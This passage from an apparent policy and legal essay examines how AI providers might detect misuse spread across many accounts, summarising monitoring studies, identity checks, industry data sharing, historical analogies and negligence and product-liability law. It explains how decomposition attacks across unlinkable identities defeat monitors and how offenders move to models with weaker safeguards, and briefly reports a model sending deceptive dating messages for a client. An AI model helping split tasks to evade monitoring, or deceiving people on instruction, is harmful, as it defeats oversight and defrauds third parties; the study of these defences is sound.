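Providers hold much of this evidence outside the text of the requests. When Anthropic attributed three distillation campaigns to Chinese companies in February 2026, it relied on IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. The accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. In another of the campaigns, the technical data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

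These clues vary in strength. A payment card usually belongs to one person or company, while an IP address may serve a whole university. Anthropic mentions in its September report that two Chinese surveillance operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that sends many customers' traffic through shared addresses. That is a reason to look further, but many unrelated customers would have used it too.

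Weak clues cause trouble because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. Among $n$ accounts there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs, or about 50 trillion for a service with 10 million accounts. A test that wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a billion would still produce 50,000 false links. A provider can compare only accounts that already look suspicious, or insist on several clues, but the clues often come together for innocent reasons. A couple who share a laptop probably share a network and a bank card too.

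One account can also carry many people's requests. Anthropic found that over ten days Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Linking the accounts led correctly to Moonshot, but a monitor that treated the network as one user would have mixed the work of unrelated customers.

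Even a correct link doesn't reveal a purpose, since the dental software firm might simply have an account for each salesperson.

### Looking for similar requests

When payment and network data don't connect two accounts, the provider can compare their requests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this to detect hacking as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with the most similar earlier requests from all users. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the latest request.

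The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic and compared this system with a monitor that judged each conversation alone.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Similar requests together | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
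| 100 | Similar requests together | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped in both settings and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But Brown and colleagues report that this advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, and a commercial service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack.

### What the requests can't show

Connecting accounts cannot always distinguish an attack from honest use. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a program. One person may control all three and combine the answers into something harmful, or three strangers may each have an honest use for their part. If the requests, their timing and the account details are the same in both cases, a monitor that sees only those things has to treat the cases alike.

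*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) proves this formally. A more capable model doesn't help, because anything it calculates from the record will be the same in both cases.

The provider can then stop attacks only by refusing honest customers as well. In the simplest case, nobody gets a second attempt, and honest and harmful requests for the same part are indistinguishable. The lowest rate of successful attacks that any monitor could achieve is

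$$\max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

where $B$ is the number of honest requests the provider refuses on average, and $D$ is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. One of the paper's calculations has 91 harmful tasks that need 365 parts in all, with one honest request for each part. Withholding one part spoils a task, so $D$ is 91, and stopping every task means refusing about 25% of the honest requests. A provider willing to refuse only 1% of them, or 3.65 on average, would still see attacks succeed 96% of the time.

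The researchers then tested ten policies on programming tasks, along with 11,393 honest "look-alike" requests for the same functions. They set limits on refusals of 1% for look-alikes and 0.5% for unrelated requests. One of the ten policies had no defence, and another had information that a real provider would lack. Of the eight realistic defences, five stayed within both limits in the main test, but attacks succeeded against them at least 97.6% of the time. The other three refused too many look-alikes and still let through about 94% of attacks. The policy with privileged information stopped every attack but refused 22% of the look-alikes.

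One of the five was an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' grouping monitor, and it blocked nothing within these limits. The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The harmless traffic in the earlier study was general coding and web tasks, most of which wouldn't have resembled the attacks. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose honest requests for exactly what the attacker needed, and they also allowed fewer mistakes. A real service has both kinds of customer, but nobody outside it knows the proportions.

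The result assumes that the provider can't connect the accounts or see where the answers are combined, and that new accounts and repeated attempts are easy to make. It also depends on how honest customers behave. When they returned through stable, recognisable accounts and the attacker had one attempt, an ideal monitor could stop every attack while refusing only about 0.8% of look-alike requests. That advantage disappears once people can keep trying after a refusal. The tasks were synthetic and models wrote the look-alike requests, so the study doesn't estimate how many real offenders escape.

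Sun and colleagues say that a provider could do better if it could reliably link a user's activity, make it significantly harder to create new identities and try repeatedly, or have some control over how people use the answers. Companies are already trying versions of all three.

### Identity checks and the price of a new account

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks the company is introducing for "a few use cases". A person must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI asks for more in its programme for security work, now called Daybreak. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants go through a government ID check and "know-your-customer" screening, the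 banking term for establishing who a client is.

Such checks make it easier to link accounts, since five accounts opened with one passport are connected to each other. They also make accounts harder to replace. Replacing them is currently easy: when Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another.

The invented fraud from earlier, which made $1,990 on 1,000 messages at one cent each, gives an idea of how expensive a new identity would have to be. If the provider closes each account after $N$ messages, a cost $F$ for each new identity removes the profit only when

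$$F \ge N(pV - c)$$

With $N$ at 1,000, that is $1,990. If the provider caught the account after ten messages, $19.90 would be enough. So a cost for new identities deters fraud best where detection is already fast, but detection is slow for requests that look like a software firm's. Although an honest firm would pay only once, $1,990 would put off many small firms.

Criminal groups can often pass an identity check with real documents. A scam centre employs real people, most of whom presumably have such documents, and some of the accounts behind the fake dating apps belonged to the studio's employees. Offenders also steal access from customers who have passed the check. In one hacking case, Anthropic found that the attacker had spent roughly three weeks using an API key, the credential that software uses to reach a model, stolen from a company. Using that key to link accounts would have led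 investigators to the company it was stolen from.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that its extra checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Permission for a named project

A provider can also approve a particular piece of work. Daybreak partly does this for customers who use OpenAI's models through their own software. According to OpenAI's support pages, an owner of the approved organisation must turn on the permission for a named project, and requests must include that project's key. The work must concern systems the customer owns or has authority to test. Organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, must also connect from approved IP addresses.

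*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better access than attackers, goes further by suggesting background checks on named staff and, for higher-risk models, secured terminals in controlled buildings.

This approach combines all three remedies. The key ties the requests together, approval takes effort to replace, and the location restrictions limit where the model can operate. Its weakness is that the provider can't verify from a request who owns a target, so it has to trust the customer or check each target.

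For everyday tasks, a provider mostly can't control what happens to the model's answers. Once a customer copies a translated email into another program, the provider can't track it. The provider has more control when the model acts as an agent and sends messages through the provider's own tool, because it can then count the recipients and stop sending after complaints. That would help with some fraud, although the dental firm's campaign would draw complaints too.

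### Sharing evidence between companies

None of this connects an email written by one company's model with a web page built by another's. The main body for making such connections is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that the forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. About a year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information such as collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum planned a trial with outside companies. The update gave no figures for accounts found or people protected. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent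 company announced that they would also use the Forum to share evidence of Chinese companies copying their models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank.

The agreement does little to protect people who receive fraudulent emails, and the April addition protects the developers themselves. The agreement defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the Forum's stated priorities include biological, chemical and nuclear dangers and advanced hacking. A fraudster who pays for an account and asks for translations does none of these things.

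Companies sometimes share evidence of ordinary misuse, as when OpenAI warned Anthropic about the Kenyan operator, but OpenAI already knew it had an offender. To catch someone whose requests look innocent at every company, companies would have to compare customers whom none of them suspected, which means pooling records about nearly everyone. Mistakes would also spread, so if one provider wrongly banned a firm, the others might refuse it too.

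A narrower exchange would carry less risk. Companies could, for example, share the bank account number that appears in a proven scam without sharing anyone's conversations. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that a mechanism that confuses them may be "too broad to be actionable".

### Three older systems

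Other industries have long had to find harmful patterns in transactions that look harmless individually. Three American systems deal with a similar problem.

| | Who must look | What triggers a report | Who can compare across companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and bank transfers | Banks | Cash transactions over $10,000 in a day, or suspicious activity, generally from $5,000 | The Treasury's financial crimes unit, which receives the reports |
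| Opioid orders | Drug manufacturers and distributors | Orders of unusual size or frequency, or that depart from the normal pattern | The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which also receives sales data |
| Synthetic DNA | The companies that make it, largely under voluntary guidance | A match with a dangerous organism, or a doubtful customer, that the company can't explain | Nobody routinely |

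Banking law makes it a crime, called structuring, to split cash transactions to avoid the report required above $10,000, even if the money was obtained legally. In the 2023 financial year, banks and other businesses filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million of large cash transactions. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that law enforcement followed up with the bank on about 4% of suspicious-activity reports. That figure understates how often the reports are used, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank.

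The Internal Revenue Service also seized money from people who had done nothing else wrong. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of the agency's structuring seizure cases and found that about nine in ten involved legally earned funds. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

An equivalent offence for AI would be hard to write. Structuring makes sense as a crime because a fixed sum triggers a report that people may try to avoid, and because cash adds up, so two deposits of $6,000 make $12,000. Requests to a model have no common unit, and almost everyone divides projects into steps. Banks also have a government office to report to and legal protection when they report.

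Opioid distributors could detect misuse more easily because they could count what they sold. Since the 1970s, federal rules had required them to design a system for spotting suspicious orders and to report those orders to the DEA. Even so, the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* reported in 2016 that distributors had shipped nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. The excess was obvious without sophisticated statistics, but the distributors made money on each sale, and the DEA, which had the sales data, was slow to act on it.

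A pharmacy could also buy from several distributors, each of which saw only its own share. Congress addressed this in 2018 by requiring the DEA to let distributors see how much a pharmacy was buying from others. The three largest distributors later agreed, in a settlement with the states, to set up an independent clearing house for their combined data. The clearing house is probably the best precedent for linking data between AI companies, because a neutral body can add up totals without giving each company its rivals' records. But the distributors' customers were licensed pharmacies at known addresses, and a town's population gives a rough idea of how many pills it needs. There is no similar way to estimate how many translations a software firm needs.

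DNA synthesis is the closest technical parallel to detecting AI misuse across accounts and companies. DNA synthesis companies compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer. Under US guidance, they should contact the FBI if they can't resolve a concern. A company can test whether one customer's orders fit together, but it can't see what the customer buys elsewhere. When MIT researchers tested 38 companies with the FBI's approval, 36 shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The test measured screening at the time, much of which was voluntary, and the fragments were far from a working virus.

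The comparison with DNA screening holds for tasks where experts can list the dangerous parts in advance, as in some hacking and biology. A screening company knows what the finished virus looks like and can check whether the pieces match it. There is no such reference for fraud, which may consist entirely of text that an honest business would also want. A DNA company also ships a physical product to an address, while an AI provider may know only a customer's email address and payment card.

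### Costs to ordinary users

To connect accounts over time, a provider has to keep records of everybody. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of what AI services can monitor, found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's Vertex AI, a service for businesses, normally keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. A fraud spread over four months would last longer than any of these periods, but keeping logs for longer would mostly mean storing the conversations of honest people.

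Investigators can also read about people who never chose the service. Anthropic uncovered real wrongdoing in the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude, but it also saw private material from Moonshot's customers, including live passwords from Chinese companies and surveillance footage of a person whom one customer was tracking.

Large business customers have negotiated a different arrangement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a customer can keep its records in its own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans the records for serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also gives the customer the full alert. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act.

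Both designs suit a bank when an employee misuses the AI or someone steals a password. They work badly when the customer is the offender, because the offender then receives the most complete warning. Anthropic lists hacking, biological weapons and stolen credentials as examples of what its software looks for, but doesn't mention fraudulent emails. The risk may be modest while these options go mainly to established companies, but if one of those companies did harm someone, an outsider would be less likely to notice.

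Identity checks exclude some people regardless of their intentions. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper IDs. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official identification, and asylum seekers often have only temporary papers. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification. OpenAI has also apologised for a technical fault in its verification process. After the fault, it removed some individuals' access and asked them to apply again.

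ID checks also create a risk for people who do have documents. Anthropic leaves ID images with its contractor, Persona, and says it doesn't copy them to its own systems. This limits the number of copies, but the images could still leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates object to AI companies collecting such data from millions of people, and that Anthropic hasn't said how many users it will check. A dissident who writes about the government under a false name has more to lose from such a collection than most fraudsters do.

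Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one alternative. These use cryptography to let someone prove a fact, such as having only one account, without giving a name. They could allow some linking with much less personal data, but someone would still have to issue them, and people without documents might not be able to get one.

### Offenders who leave

Closer monitoring also gives offenders a reason to go elsewhere. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some had moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans hindered them. Mali's surveillance platform was already running on local models when Anthropic banned its builder. Others move to a different commercial model. Anthropic saw Zhipu's staff switch from Fable to an older Claude model and another American company's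 model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

Monitoring still has some value. If 60 of every 100 banned fraudsters moved to a downloaded model that was 90% as useful to them, and the other 40 stopped, the bans would prevent 46% of the harm, since $1 - 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.46$. These numbers are invented, and Klein gave no figure for how many people move. Running a good model also takes equipment and some skill, which a consultant building a spying system has and a small-time fraudster may lack.

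The move also makes misuse harder to detect, because a model on the offender's own computer sends no records to anyone. OpenAI could see the "kill" values that exposed the Cambodian romance scam only because the scammers were using ChatGPT. If they had written their reports with a downloaded model, no AI company could have noticed the scam, and the first sign of it would have been a complaint from a victim.

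The benefit of monitoring all customers more closely therefore depends on what the abusers are using the model for. Losing access to the best commercial models can seriously slow a difficult hacking operation, but a fraudster who needs only translations loses little by leaving. The customers who stay lose the same amount of privacy in either case.

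## Carelessness and defective products: liability without intent

When an AI provider decides that closer monitoring would cost too much, someone who doesn't use its service may bear the loss from misuse. Suppose a dentist pays $2,000 for booking software that doesn't exist, and later learns that the fraudster used a general-purpose model to write and translate the sales email. The fraudster has disappeared, so she considers suing the model's provider.

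Her claim would fall under tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation from whoever wronged them. If the provider knew about the fraud and helped anyway, she might accuse it of aiding and abetting. More likely it knew nothing, and she would have to argue that it was careless or that its model was a defective product.

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. The details vary between American states.

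### Duty to a stranger

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The dentist therefore doesn't need a contract with the provider.

People generally have no legal duty to control strangers. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives two exceptions, for defendants who had custody of the wrongdoer, as a prison does, and for those who actively increased the danger. An AI provider has no custody of its customers, so the first exception does not apply.

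Much therefore depends on whether the dentist complains that the provider failed to stop the fraudster, which asks it to control a stranger, or that its own conduct was careless in designing and running the service. A federal judge in California accepted the second kind of argument in *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*, a suit over Apple's AirTag tracking device. Chhabria (2024) reasoned that the stalking victims were asking Apple only to take ordinary care in its own business, not to control stalkers.

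A court can still decide that a whole category of business owes no duty. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a standard summary of American law under which car dealers have no duty to check that their customers hold driving licences. Selling cars is ordinary and useful, and judges are wary of letting juries decide case by case which customers a dealer should have turned away. An AI provider could make the same argument about translating emails. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to hold that developers should never be liable for misuse, but accepts that courts may need to limit the duty.

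English law takes a similar approach. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose legal statements are influential but not binding, considers that a person who creates a "source of danger" can be liable when someone else exploits it, but that such cases are rare. In a 1935 case, a driver left two horses unattended in a busy street, and they bolted when a boy threw a stone at them. The driver's employer had to compensate a policeman who was hurt stopping them. In a 1987 Scottish case, vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The owner was not liable because it didn't know that vandals had been starting fires there. An AI model that can break into computer networks, released without safeguards, would be more comparable to the unattended horses than a translation feature would.

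### The user's crime and the chain of causation

The dentist must also show that the fraud would not have happened if the provider had been careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim may never learn that a criminal used AI, let alone which system. Even if she finds out, the fraudster might have succeeded without it.

Under this requirement, every victim can lose her case even if the missing safeguard was worth having. In the earlier invented example, some banned fraudsters moved to other models, and the bans prevented 46% of the harm. If that were all a court knew, each victim could show only a 46% chance that a ban would have spared her. Civil courts normally require more than 50%, so each victim would lose. The dentist would need evidence about her own fraudster, for example that he spoke no Portuguese and had nowhere else to get a translation.

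Van der Merwe and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their own example of misuse. A company releases a model without studying how people might misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of property damage. They specify that the criminal could not have done this without the model, or with a version that had such safeguards.

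The fraudster's decision to commit a crime may also break the chain of causation. Under California law, as Chhabria describes it, a third party's act breaks the chain only if both the act and the injury were unforeseeable. Providers would struggle to argue that fraud was unforeseeable, since their usage policies forbid it and some providers publish reports about it. According to Choi, a developer has a better argument when someone else has retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour.

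Judges do not always apply foreseeability so literally. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it a "nebulous and pliable concept" and note that a court may declare an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought it would be bad for society to hold them liable. States have disagreed about gunmakers' liability and may also disagree about the liability of AI developers.

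### When the victim has lost only money

The dentist's biggest problem may be that her loss was purely financial. Negligence law mainly compensates bodily injury and property damage, along with resulting expenses such as medical bills. Choi explains that courts often reject claims for financial loss alone, because such losses can spread almost without limit and because courts expect people to divide financial risks by contract. But a victim who never had a chance to make a contract with the provider couldn't have divided the risk that way. A minority of courts allow these claims if the group of possible victims is limited and identifiable, and courts have made some exceptions for data breaches. An email fraud that could reach any dental practice in several countries doesn't fit the first exception well.

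A stalking victim has a stronger claim if the stalker physically injures her than if he only frightens her, because courts have often refused to compensate emotional distress without a physical injury. They have relaxed this rule somewhat.

Ramakrishnan identifies a similar gap, which he calls the "remedial black-hole problem". If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, the customer may recover nothing under existing negligence law, because the loss is purely financial. He proposes a new duty for developers to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person had done them.

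The new duty would do little to help the dentist. A human translator who innocently translated the email would not have committed fraud, so the model's conduct wouldn't trigger it. The duty might help people deceived by the fake dating profiles that Claude ran, because the model itself sent the false messages. But it did so on the studio's instructions, and a court would have to decide whether Anthropic had been careless in allowing that.

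### What counts as reasonable care

A victim who gets past these obstacles still has to show that the provider took less care than a reasonable company would have. Choi describes this as an objective standard. A developer can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a common safety technique, but it doesn't have to adopt every new research result. This limit matters for stateful monitoring, because some of the most promising methods have been tested only on artificial data.

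If a provider followed its own usage policy and review procedures, that is evidence of care. It can't be a complete defence, because any company could then protect itself by writing an undemanding policy. A provider that broke its own rules may still have met its legal duty, since those rules may require more than the law does, so the breach is evidence of carelessness but not conclusive.

Keeping good records can also hurt a company in court. According to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026), Apple acknowledged in internal documents that the AirTag's safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent" malicious use, and that the company should have consulted domestic abuse organisations before launch. The plaintiffs now rely on those documents. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating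 their own products. If a provider measures how many fraudsters its monitoring misses, a future plaintiff may use the results as evidence against it.

Following standard industry practice is not always enough either. The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. The crews of other tugs had heard the weather forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two tugs had no working radio. Only one towing company routinely supplied its tugs with radios. The judge, Learned Hand, still held the tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. If every AI provider used only filters that retained nothing from earlier conversations, a court could decide that the whole industry was careless.

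Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a company's failure to follow safety standards common in its industry as strong evidence of negligence. A provider that ignored a monitoring method all its main competitors used would therefore need to justify that choice.

Choi thinks a standard closer to the one for doctors and lawyers may suit AI better, because AI methods are changing quickly and decades of argument have not produced agreement on what counts as reasonable software development. Courts judge doctors and lawyers largely by the established practices of their field and accept more than one school of thought. Under this approach, experts would have to testify about what developers actually do, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

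The comparison with medicine is weak, though, because medical custom comes from a large profession whose members mostly treat people they have met. A handful of companies would largely set the custom for advanced AI, and the people harmed by misuse would have no say in it. Under the doctor's standard, the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* would probably not have been liable.

### Working out whether a precaution is worth its cost

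In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Monitoring reduces the probability of harm without removing it, so the useful comparison is

$$B < (P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{with}}) \times L$$

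Suppose that monitoring costs $4 million a year and cuts the chance of a $100 million loss from 6% to 1%. The expected saving is

$$(0.06 - 0.01) \times \$100\text{ million} = \$5\text{ million}$$

If the monitoring costs $4 million and saves $5 million, leaving it out looks careless. But if it also does $2 million of harm to customers whom the provider wrongly blocks, its full burden is $6 million, which is more than it saves, and leaving it out no longer looks careless.

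Wrongful blocks can easily cause that much harm. The imaginary detector that monitored 10 million accounts wrongly flagged 99,990 of them. If the provider suspended them all at once, and each suspension cost the customer $20, the harm would total almost $2 million.

Reviewing the flagged accounts in stages would remove nearly all of this harm, since only about ten honest customers would lose their accounts. But it would catch only 770 offenders instead of 950. If the $5 million saving fell in the same proportion, it would be about $4.05 million, barely more than the $4 million cost of monitoring, and the provider would also have to pay for the extra reviews. A small error in any of these estimates could change whether the provider counts as careless.

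The formula is mainly a way to organise the argument. Nobody outside a provider knows the real figures, and the provider may not know them either. Jurors rarely see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation.

The rule against claims for purely financial loss also weakens the formula's effect on companies. If the whole $100 million were money taken by fraudsters, society would gain from the monitoring, but a provider that expected courts to reject the victims' claims would save almost nothing by paying for it.

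### Is a model a defective product?

Victims can also turn to product liability, which developed for manufactured goods and focuses on the product's condition rather than the maker's behaviour. In practice the two overlap because, as Choi notes, courts now decide most product cases by asking what was reasonable.

It is still unclear whether a model counts as a product. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. But the law is changing. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) describes a federal ruling on claims that social media had harmed young people. The companies argued that their platforms were not products, but the court rejected part of this "all or nothing" argument and let some design claims proceed. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot made by Character.AI.

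Even if a model is a product, monitoring may not be part of it. A model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are the same whether or not the provider's staff review suspicious accounts. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability focuses too much on finished products and too little on a company's procedures. A complaint that the provider should have noticed a pattern across forty conversations is about a procedure, so it fits negligence better than product liability.

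The dentist would have to show that the design was defective, since the model worked as intended and her copy of the email contained no error. California courts use two tests for defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary users would expect. This test fits misuse poorly because the person misusing the product, like the fraudster here, gets what he expected from it. In the AirTag case, Chhabria declined to apply the test, partly because the complaint was that buyers used the device to harm other people, not that it endangered the buyers themselves.

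The other test compares the design's risks with its benefits. The result usually depends on whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. Many states require the victim to identify such a design. In California, once the victim has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, which helps a victim who cannot see how the product works.

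The maker must also allow for foreseeable misuse. In California, misuse is a complete defence only when it was so unforeseeable that it should count as the sole cause of the injury.

For some AI products, a safer design is easy to imagine. An agent that sends bulk email could limit how many strangers it contacts until the customer has proved their identity. A safer design for translation is much harder to imagine, because an honest software firm needs translation as much as a fraudster does.

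### The AirTag lawsuits

The suit against Apple is probably the closest precedent, because stalkers used the AirTag for what it was designed to do. The device, which costs $29 and is about the size of a quarter, is meant for finding things like keys. It reports its location through other people's nearby Apple devices. Thirty-eight people in the United States and Canada said that stalkers had used AirTags to follow them.

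Apple had included safeguards. An iPhone would warn its owner that an unknown AirTag was travelling with them, and an AirTag separated from its owner would make a sound. The plaintiffs said that the warning originally took 72 hours and still took hours after Apple improved it, that the sound was too quiet, and that people could buy AirTags with the speaker disabled. One plaintiff, Àine O'Neill, received a warning only after an AirTag had recorded where she lived and worked. She never found it, and eventually gave up her acting career in Los Angeles and moved back to Ireland.

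In March 2024, Chhabria allowed negligence and product claims by O'Neill and two other Californians to proceed, but called it "a close question". He had to assume that their allegations were true. He dismissed two other Californians' claims, with permission to try again. One of them had heard a beep and found an AirTag sewn into his son's Batman doll. The safeguards seemed to have worked in his case, so he had not shown that a defect in them caused his distress. A victim therefore has to connect the injury to a particular missing or faulty safeguard.

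Apple relied heavily on an earlier case about the iPhone. A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, had crashed into a family's car, and a California court held that Apple had no duty to design the phone to prevent this. Chhabria distinguished the two products on several grounds. The table applies the same comparison to the dental fraud.

| | iPhone and the car crash | AirTag and stalking | General-purpose model and the dental fraud |
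|---|---|---|---|
| What the product does | Many things | Tracks location | Many things |
| How the harm arises | The driver is distracted while using it | Directly from the tracking | From a lie in an email that the model helped write |
| What has to happen after the sale | The driver looks at the phone, makes a call, misses a hazard and crashes | The buyer uses it to stalk someone | The fraudster obtains the email, sends it, and persuades the dentist to pay |
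| Value to the public | Central to daily life | Useful, but much less important | High, for a very wide range of work |

On most of these points, a general-purpose model looks more like the iPhone, so the AirTag ruling helps the dentist less than it first seems to. Chhabria also warned that the result could differ for another product.

Two other parts of his reasoning are more useful to her. He gave weight to how much control Apple had over the AirTag's design and how little victims had. An AI provider has even more control, since it runs the model, keeps records of its use and can close accounts. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download loses most of that control.

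Chhabria also refused to let Apple defend the AirTag by citing the value of its whole location network, because the company could stop making AirTags without affecting the rest of the network. A victim of AI misuse might therefore do better to sue over a specific product, such as an agent that sends bulk email, than over the model behind it. The provider would reply that the model performs all the product's important functions.

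The litigation continued without settling whether Apple was careless. In November 2024, according to Midpage's case summary, *Hughes v. Apple, Inc* (2024), the court dismissed product claims from some states whose laws differed from California's but kept the negligence claims. Mealey's' *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag ‘Stalking’ Victims Suing Apple* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge refused to let the case proceed on behalf of three nationwide groups of victims. MacRumors says that he cited differences between state laws and the individual nature of each stalking incident. Top Class Actions (2026) adds that the named victims could not seek an order changing Apple's conduct towards everyone because they could not show that stalkers would track them with AirTags again.

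Many of the victims then sued separately. Field (2026), in *Apple Hit With Suits Over AirTag Stalking Risks, Again*, counted more than a dozen new cases in early May, while Top Class Actions counted at least 16 and MacRumors more than 30. Lauren Hughes, after whom the original case was named, also filed again. Another suit followed in October, according to AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026). None of these reports mentions a trial or a finding that the AirTag was defective.

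The refusal to certify a class would matter even more in a fraud case. A stalking victim who has lost her home and career may have a claim large enough to interest a lawyer, but someone who has lost $2,000 probably doesn't. Fraud victims would need to sue as a group, but a court might find that each had received a different email, believed it for different reasons and lived under a different state's law.

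Apple is also defending a claim that it failed to warn people about fake cryptocurrency wallets in its App Store, according to Law360's *Apple Wants Fake Crypto Wallet Apps Suit Tossed*. Apple argues that the suit would make it liable for the conduct of criminal scammers. An AI provider would probably make the same argument in response to the dentist.

### Negligence or strict liability

Some scholars would make developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless, a rule called strict liability. A judge in an English case of 1880 made the moral argument for it, saying that anyone who profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that if the profits can't cover the damage, the machine shouldn't be in use. Strict liability would also spare victims the expense of finding out what went wrong inside the company. Choi argues that a developer that must always pay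 has a reason to use whatever it knows about reducing harm. But if the developer doesn't know how to prevent the harm at reasonable cost, the rule only makes its activity more expensive.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that negligence law can't deal with a model that is dangerous in ways nobody knows how to prevent, because courts consider whether a company should have taken some extra precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. He seems right about the law, although a jury might find it hard to say that a company should not have released a product that millions of people use. Neither argument applies much to the dentist, whose loss came from a model that worked predictably.

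Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is more persuasive for ordinary misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm in both cases. Since it receives only part of the benefit to honest users, it would have good reason to make the model worse at teaching and email for everybody.

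Weil and others suggest subsidising useful AI to make up for this. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the model responds to individual requests. A developer that received a large grant would still save money by withholding every answer that might lead to a claim. A subsidy for each useful answer would solve the problem in theory, but no government could realistically administer it.

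A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. It would not cover email or translation, so it would not help the dentist. Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. An AI that can attack a power grid by itself may qualify, but it is less clear whether an AI that finds flaws in complicated software should, or one that finds them only in simple software.

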